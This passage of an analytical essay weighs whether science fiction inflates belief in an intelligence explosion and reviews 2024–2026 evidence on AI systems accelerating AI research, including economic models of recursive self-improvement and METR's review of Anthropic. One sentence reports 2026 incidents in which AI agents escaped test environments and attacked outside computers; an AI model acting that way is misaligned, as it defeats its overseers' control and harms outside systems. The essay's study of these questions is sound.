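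Someone who distrusted dianetics because it appeared in a fiction magazine would have been right, and had some reason, since such magazines do not check clinical claims. But in 1944 the same editor had printed Cleve Cartmill's story "Deadline", which drew on published physics and described a uranium bomb closely enough that wartime security officers visited the editor's office. Two cases cannot show how often ideas from fiction magazines turn out to be true, but people settled both questions by experiment, and the author's profession would have been a poor substitute for that evidence.

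### Beliefs that do not depend on the facts

A better version of the objection avoids the genetic fallacy. A belief's origin matters when people would have formed the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose engineers expect superhuman machines because they loved stories about them as teenagers. They would have loved the stories just as much if no such machine were possible, so their expectation is not evidence of whether one is possible.

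To apply this to the Singularity, a critic has to show that stories really do raise people's estimates. An experiment on forecasters suggests how they might. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, started from a rule of probability, that two events together can never be more likely than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the same suspension would follow. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension. An invasion was only one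 way relations might break down, so the second scenario had to be less likely, yet its average estimate was more than three times as high.

Tversky and Kahneman explained that a detailed scenario can seem more representative of how the world works than the outcome alone. A break in relations is hard to picture without a stated reason, and the invasion supplies one. Yudkowsky argued in *Burdensome Details* that forecasters should be alarmed by the word "and", and that those in the study should have divided their estimate for the longer story by at least four. Dividing it by 3.4 would only have made the two groups' estimates equal.

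The same arithmetic applies to stories about machines. Suppose a reader gives a 20 per cent chance that someone will build a superhuman machine, a 50 per cent chance that it will escape if built, and a 10 per cent chance that it will remake the economy within a week if it escapes. By these estimates, the whole story has a 1 per cent chance of happening, though it is much easier to imagine than its first step alone. The same caution applies to detailed scenarios offered as forecasts, such as *AI 2027*.

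A detailed story can also correct an estimate that was too low. If the analysts who considered only the break in relations had not thought of Poland, the sentence about the invasion alerted the others to a real danger. In that case, the first group should have rated the break at least as likely as the others rated the invasion and the break together. Fiction may have helped readers in the same way with AI, by making them consider a possibility they had overlooked. But the experiment tested only one added clause, so it cannot show how much a lifetime of films changes anyone's view of the Singularity.

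In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky, though himself an advocate, warned against using films as evidence. When he tried to introduce people to advanced AI, they first mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He objected that an author chooses events because they make a good story and then presents each one as certain. People who start from a film tend to adjust its plot a little and leave other possibilities unexamined. A sceptic may also think only of *Terminator*, find it absurd and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

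### What researchers read

The objection is strongest if stories influenced the experts whose estimates everyone else relies on. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. In *What AI researchers read*, they find that literature plays a role in six areas: choosing research topics, choosing a career, forming a community, explaining science to the public, thinking about ethics, and imagining how technology and society might develop together.

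They describe this as a pilot study, and it supports only modest conclusions. If half of twenty randomly chosen researchers said that a novel had influenced their career, the true share in the profession could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. Memories of what inspired a career are also unreliable. Even if reading Asimov led someone to choose a career, the objection requires that it also led them to believe a forecast. The influential reading is not always science fiction, either. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) used Herbert Simon's papers to argue that literature more generally had influenced his life and work.

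Fisher and Severini found a less visible way that Singularity thinking could have influenced Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, he rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and based his expectations on surveys of experts instead. But if many of those experts had absorbed Singularity thinking, the surveys would repeat Vinge's forecast with the authority of social science. The samples give some reason for concern, because in the more recent survey only 31 per cent of those asked responded, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a related claim in *Vico’s Singularity*. He argues that Silicon Valley's main dispute about AI is between people who fear a catastrophe and people who expect humans to flourish with AI's help, and he traces both sides to Vinge's 1993 paper.

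A shared source matters because agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to endorse a forecast if it is right as if it is wrong. Ten experts who judged separately would multiply the odds in its favour by 2^10, or about a thousand, while ten who all took it from the same essay would multiply them only by two. Real experts fall somewhere between, since they have read some of the same authors but also know their own field. Fisher and Severini infer the influence rather than measure it. A survey could measure it by asking respondents what they had read and comparing their estimates.

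Some experts have plainly changed their minds because of evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said in 2023 that he used to think machines cleverer than people were thirty to fifty years away or more. He changed his mind after seeing what language models could do, though one case does not establish how the rest of the profession formed its views. Hinton also gave the critics some support. Fisher and Severini report that he attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and added that he was "mildly depressed".

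### The later critics

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang criticized the idea of an intelligence explosion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, 2021). He compared Good's argument to St Anselm's proof that God must exist because God is by definition the greatest being anyone can imagine. He thought both arguments rely too heavily on a definition, since Good's ultraintelligent machine can by definition design better machines.

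Chiang gave the compiler as a real example of software that improves itself. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Programmers can write a better compiler and have it translate its own code, which makes it run faster. Repeating the process brings no further gain, because the faster version produces the same output. To make more progress, someone has to think of a better compiler. Chiang argued that repeated improvement does happen in human civilisation, where millions of people build on each other's inventions, but he saw no example of one mind doing it alone.

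The compiler is a good counterexample to the idea that any program able to work on itself will keep improving. It does not cover a program that can think of a better design, and the dispute is about whether such a program can exist. Defenders can also use Chiang's point about civilisation in their reply. If progress needs many researchers, a company with one capable artificial researcher could run thousands of copies of it. The copies might all make the same mistakes, and they would still need equipment and experiments, but the objection would then be about how fast the process could go rather than whether it could happen.

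Charles Stross, whose novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows a family through a Singularity, apologised in a 2023 talk called "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from a joke about a company that proudly builds the horrible device from a novel written to warn against it. Stross said that science-fiction writers are entertainers who need to earn a living, and that if their books predict anything correctly, it is by coincidence. He complained that a few technology billionaires had grown up on such books and now had the money to try to make them real. Because Stross wrote such stories himself, his statement is good evidence that nobody should use them as forecasts, but it does not affect Good's argument.

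The artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes the broadest case against science fiction's influence in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He grants that the genre has inspired generations of engineers and can supply useful metaphors for thought experiments, but argues that it also makes certain ideas canonical regardless of their merit and crowds out alternatives. He also criticises much of its prose and suggests that scientists' taste for it may be a sign of immaturity, but neither point bears on what machines can do.

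More usefully, he borrows an earlier writer's suggestion to replace the word "superintelligence" or "Singularity" with "magic" or "deity" and see whether the meaning changes. "The Singularity will solve climate change" means almost the same after the substitution, so it had little content to begin with. Good's argument does not survive the substitution. He reasons that a superintelligence could design better machines because design is an intellectual activity, but nothing about magic implies an ability to design machines. The test therefore counts against the slogans that Naam complained of, but not against the argument that philosophers discuss.

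Grba also argues that nobody can calibrate forecasts of superintelligence, because there is no agreed measure of intelligence and the event has no precedent. The lack of an agreed measure is the more serious weakness. The first nuclear chain reaction had no precedent either, but physicists could forecast it once they had counted the neutrons.

Fisher and Severini place much of the burden of argument on those who say that a transformation is inevitable. In their view the dispute depends on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stall. They hold that the answers cannot be scientifically proved. They may be right, but researchers can still gather evidence on the third question. Fisher and Severini are equally critical of sceptics who trust a favourite curve. In 2005 Modis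 fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent. He offered the figure only as a rough guide, but it shows that a habit of thought can produce a wrong forecast without any influence from fiction.

### When readers build what they have read

If fiction inspires the people who build AI, it may help to bring about what it depicts. A belief that began as entertainment would then have some connection with the truth. Rocketry provides a precedent. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, told H. G. Wells in a letter that *The War of the Worlds* had made a deep impression on him. Hermann Oberth, another pioneer, read Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* as a boy.

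Verne launched his travellers from a cannon about 274 metres long, at roughly 11 kilometres a second. Reaching a speed v over a length d takes an acceleration of v²/2d, here about 22,000 times that of gravity, which would have killed the passengers instantly. Oberth got the goal of spaceflight from Verne, but he worked out that the cannon could not carry people and turned to rockets.

Fiction can influence a goal in this way, as well as how many people pursue it and how much money they raise. It may also increase the pressure to hurry. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in a coming transformation gives companies and governments a reason to get there first, which speeds up the work and makes the belief look better founded. These effects bear on one condition in Chalmers's argument, that nobody stops the research or loses interest in it, but they do not affect whether each generation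 of machines can produce a better one. The dream of perpetual motion inspired inventors for centuries, but none of them achieved it.

Science fiction may not always encourage people to build the technology it describes. Wells's novel gave Szilard a reason for secrecy, and films about murderous computers may have made some voters and officials more cautious about AI. Anyone who claims that science fiction is bringing about the Singularity has to weigh such effects against the encouragement it gives, and a pilot study of twenty readers is not enough to do that.

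### What an origin can show

Odds make it possible to say how much an origin should change someone's mind. Suppose that a reader gives the Singularity a 5 per cent chance on the arguments alone, which is odds of 1 to 19. A new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Stories about thinking machines sell well whether or not anyone can build one, so the ratio for the existence of the stories is close to 1, and the estimate should stay near 5 per cent. A reader whose estimate has risen from 5 to 50 per cent after years of films and excited conversation has in effect used a ratio of 19. Once he learns where the extra confidence came from, he should return to 5 per cent but not drop to zero, because his other reasons are unaffected.

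The ratio can differ from 1 when a writer has special knowledge. A story based on current research, as Cartmill's was, may be how the public first hears of a real possibility, and readers can then look up the research. The ratio also applies to each part of a claim separately. If the only support for a detail, such as a machine's hatred of people, is that it appears in many films, the detail is no more credible than if those films didn't exist.

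The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who dismisses the Singularity because it sounds like a film. It would sound like one whether or not it was going to happen, so the resemblance should not make it seem any less or more likely. In 1933, having read about atomic bombs in a novel was no better a reason to laugh at them than to believe in them. Both sceptics and believers had reason to reconsider in 1939, when physicists measured the neutrons released by uranium fission.

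## AI systems that do AI research, and what has been measured, 2024–2026

Physicists settled the question of atomic bombs by counting neutrons. The comparable measurement for an intelligence explosion is how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Nobody could measure this while people did all the research. AI began doing some of the work around 2023, when engineers at AI companies started asking chatbots for short pieces of code. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing enough of it that economists, companies and outside investigators were arguing over figures for this effect.

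People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, according to a 2026 note by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Some apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for an AI that builds its successor without human help. Some feedback has existed for years, but no AI has yet built its successor alone, so whether a headline announcing recursive self-improvement is true may depend on which meaning it uses.

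### The r condition

Recent economic models reduce much of the question to one exponent. Let Q be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let S be how capable the software is. The models assume that

S = Q^r

If r is 1.2, doubling Q multiplies S by about 2.3. If r is 0.8, it multiplies S by about 1.7. Now suppose that AI takes over all the research, and that the amount it does each year is proportional to S. Then

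dQ/dt = k·Q^r

where k is a positive constant. This is the equation that von Foerster applied to population, with r in place of a, so growth is hyperbolic if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of Q takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long for r = 1.2 and 1.15 times for r = 0.8.

If the first doubling takes a year and r is 1.2, the tenth doubling takes three and a half months, and all ten take less than six years. The formula reaches infinity after 7.7 years, though a shortage of chips or energy would limit growth before then. If r is 0.8, the tenth doubling takes three and a half years, and all ten take twenty years. Even though machines do all the research, progress continues forever at a slower and slower rate.

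Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it may not if ideas become harder to find or if something other than research ability slows the process.

S has to measure how much AI research the software can do. Thorstad's figures for computer chips imply an r of about 5 if S is the number of transistors. But a chip with twice as many transistors does not do twice as much chip design, so that 5 cannot be used in the equation.

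### Estimates on both sides of 1

In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson looked at how fast research effort had improved AI algorithms. They concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, which in this model means an r above 1, but they did not claim that it would.

Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate r from two growth rates. One is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The other is the growth of research effort, which combines researchers with the computing power used for experiments and for AI systems that help with the research. If efficiency doubles more often than effort does, r is greater than 1.

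They collected published estimates of both. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. The table gives the r that each gain would imply.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort doubles yearly | r if it triples yearly |
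|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of 1, so believers and sceptics can each cite a published figure that supports their view. The companies have better data, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power the companies use for AI systems that help with research.

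While people still do much of the research, even an r well above 1 is not enough to make progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by two other factors: how much research effort grows as AI improves, and how much AI improves as algorithms do. Progress accelerates only if the product exceeds 1. They calibrate this condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and find that one extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own), based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

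Naam reports in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, by Epoch's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Five gains of 15 per cent compound to a doubling, so the loop sustains itself if research productivity doubles every time the horizon does. Five gains of 9 per cent compound to a total gain of only 54 per cent.

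By this estimate, acceleration was not yet self-sustaining in 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain has been rising. In the note, the two METR researchers, who also co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the ratio in Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear fission, and the dividing line is again 1. The speed of progress alone would not show which side of that line a company is on. Its number could pass 1 before anyone noticed faster progress, or the company could progress very fast while staying below 1, for instance by spending more each year.

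### What might hold the loop up

Training a new model from scratch takes months, and researchers often have to run expensive experiments to test an idea. Eth and Davidson considered both bottlenecks and found possible ways around them. For example, better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so each round might take less time than the last.

Experiments look like the more serious of the two constraints. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a public model, and the rest for final training runs. A shortage of computing power matters little if clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, a million artificial researchers would spend most of their time waiting.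 One attempt to estimate how far researchers and computing power can replace each other was inconclusive.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose a model depends on two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The computing power needed falls to 50.5% of what it was, so the system becomes about twice as efficient and then stops gaining until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and while it lasts it might look exactly like the start of an intelligence explosion.

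### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave an unusually detailed account of AI's role in a company's research. Its internal figures are all self-reported, and a Claude model judged some of them. The table lists the main figures and their limits.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% of merged code in May 2026; low single digits before February 2025 | A share of the code, not a gain in speed |
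| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | By Anthropic's account, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Staff estimates of their own output with AI | 4 times (median of 130 people, March 2026) | Developers can overestimate such gains |
| Speeding up a small training program | 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs 4–8 hours for 4-fold | Depends on how slow the starting code was |
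| Choosing a better next step than a researcher | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Covers 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

The last measure matters most for Good's argument because it concerns judgement. To check for bias, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been good. The models' suggestions came out better than the researcher's move only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude often gave a useful second opinion when the researcher had made a mistake, but replacing the researcher would have lost many good decisions.

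Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

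Code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produced code faster than people could review it. The company thinks progress might stall if larger models and more data cannot produce good judgement, but considers a stall unlikely. It expects gains to keep compounding while people set the direction, and says full self-improvement is plausible but not inevitable. Anthropic sells Claude, which is a reason to look for outside evidence.

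### Naam's case against a runaway

Naam supplied some of that evidence in September 2026. In 2014 he had told Dvorsky that superhuman machines were possible but would not arrive in a sudden leap, and he still holds that position. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, and thinks machines are already superhuman in chess, Go and parts of mathematics, where a computer can check every answer. He doubts that this will lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough. He can now argue from measurements of AI systems doing research, whereas in 2014 he had to argue from the example of corporations.

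Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI, which published how often its models completed real research tasks inside the company. On tasks that would take a person less than fifteen minutes, they succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Their time horizon at 80 per cent success, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that they complete at that rate, was about fifteen minutes and had not grown noticeably by July. On METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of three hours at the same success rate. Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for that difference to fully explain.

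A research project consists of many short tasks, so small failure rates compound. A model that succeeds at each step 86 per cent of the time will complete a twenty-step project without help only about 5 per cent of the time. A model that notices its own mistakes and tries again would do much better, so the figure is better evidence of how much supervision the models of 2026 needed than of how far automation can go.

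Anthropic has published a graph of Claude's role in the company's research. Naam points out that, in this graph, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completes none autonomously. The share of tasks that AI takes part in is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to working alone.

Naam calculates that the feedback loop, as it stood in 2026, would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. At the rate AI systems were improving, closing a 1.7-fold gap might take a year or two, and closing a tenfold gap much longer. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

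### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Naam had also argued that the overall pace of AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. A report METR published on 5 November contradicts this, at least for one company.

Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal data and interview its staff from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

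METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, a company progressing at twice its old rate would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI.

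Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic, which is a reason to trust its judgement. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the company's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found it inadequately supported.

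METR acknowledged other weaknesses, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real gain. The pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. METR saw no strong obstacle that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

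In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. This figure need not conflict with the lower one. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, all the work together gets done about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2.2 times. Any large further gain would then have to come from speeding up the work that people still do themselves, such as choosing problems and judging results.

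A doubled pace also does not yet amount to explosive growth. On a chart of Anthropic's scores over time, the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. If five points double the time horizon, a steeper straight line on such a chart means faster exponential growth, while hyperbolic growth would require the line to keep getting steeper. Anthropic estimated the speed-up in its documents at 1.5 or more in September and later at 1.7, and METR then estimated it at 1.9. These are successive estimates of much the same period, so their rise does not show that progress kept accelerating. METR's estimate was higher than the previous one partly because it included unreleased models.

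Increased spending may also explain part of the change. A loop sustains itself only if progress accelerates without ever larger outside inputs. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows OpenAI's daily spending on coding agents for its median researcher rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, equivalent to $150,000 a year at 250 working days. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Faster progress at a rising cost is what we would expect to see if r were below 1 and investors were still willing to pay.

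Anthropic has defined a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing AI research. In August the company did not think its models had reached the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, read the November report as showing that they had.

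On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, in a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that the model was not considered to have met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The announcement is partly a forecast, so results from 2027 models could disprove it.

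### A story with predictions attached

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, describes a company whose AI systems take over its research and reach superintelligence before the end of 2027. Its length and detail make it persuasive in the way that Tversky and Kahneman described. Unlike most science fiction, though, it makes dated numerical predictions that readers can check.

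Its authors estimated early in 2026 that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace the story predicted for 2025, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. According to Naam, they later said that events were following the story more closely than they had expected.

The grade for one prediction depends heavily on the measure. In the story, the best models succeed at 80 per cent of coding tasks that take people about eleven hours by July 2026. Extrapolating from the Epoch index gives about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and about eleven for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, so by that measure the prediction came true about two months late. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the models' horizon was fifteen minutes, a forty-fourth of the predicted length.

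In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the pace at Anthropic doubled several months earlier than in the story. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also by Mowshowitz, describes how the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano both revised their forecasts after METR's report. They responded better than G. Harry Stine, who kept his beliefs after his projections failed. But a correct date for one milestone lends little support to the later parts of the story, which depend on steps that nobody has yet observed.

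### Better at AI research, and at what else?

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, the ability to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, the ability to do the work that the economy needs. Good treated intelligence as one thing, so in his argument a machine that designs better machines is also better at everything else. In Cunningham and colleagues' account, only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, so the loop could accelerate while progress in medicine or management did not. Those fields may supply too little data or no quick way to check an answer. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues similarly that automating AI research is not enough for general superintelligence.

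Others expect the skills to spread. Noahpinion summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in a few years from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems. Much of the work in both fields is persistently trying many promising ideas. If Patel is right, models may gain the judgement they lacked in 2026 as suddenly as they gained mathematical ability. However, mathematicians can often check a proof by computer, while testing a new idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment.

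Change outside the laboratory may be slower still. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt new applications, however fast laboratories invent new methods. Their argument is about adoption, so a doubled pace of research at Anthropic does not refute it. Anthropic agrees in part, noting that a more intelligent system would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

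None of the measurements bears on whether people can live on as software or whether history will become impossible to predict. Nor do the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked outside computers. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* discusses these incidents alongside Vinge's forecast. The incidents are evidence that companies could not fully control their systems, but a system can be hard to control without being able to design a better one.

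### What would count before 2030

An explosion should keep raising the pace after the doubling. If Anthropic's rate rose from twice the old one to three and then four times, with research spending growing no faster than before, that would suggest that r is greater than 1 and the bottlenecks are weak. A run of new models that each raised research productivity by more than Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent a point would suggest the same. Models that began to finish research projects of weeks or months without help would also be evidence for an explosion, since people would then no longer set the pace.

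If the pace instead stayed near twice the old rate, or fell back, while AI did a growing share of the research, that would count against an explosion. A constant pace would be little evidence if AI's share also stayed constant, because the effect of giving AI more of the research would not have been tested.

Some forecasts can be checked soon. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, the extrapolation was wrong, but that would not refute Good's argument, since he set no speed for the early rounds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent.

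Deliberate delays complicate these tests. In an essay of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, to improve security and safety. He also wanted Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay. A pause is one of Chalmers's defeaters, and advocates could use it to excuse a missed date. But a pause of known length excuses only a delay of similar length, so a six-week pause could not explain a two-year delay.

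Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 had about 56 months left in the spring of 2026, when Mythos Preview managed three-hour tasks at 80 per cent success. If the length of task that models can handle at that rate of success doubles every seven months, as it did in the longer record that Anthropic cites, then by the end of 2030 they will handle tasks that take a person four or five months. If it doubles every four months, the recent rate, they will handle tasks that would take a person about 25 years. Both trends are exponential, whereas in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would fall below four months and keep shrinking.
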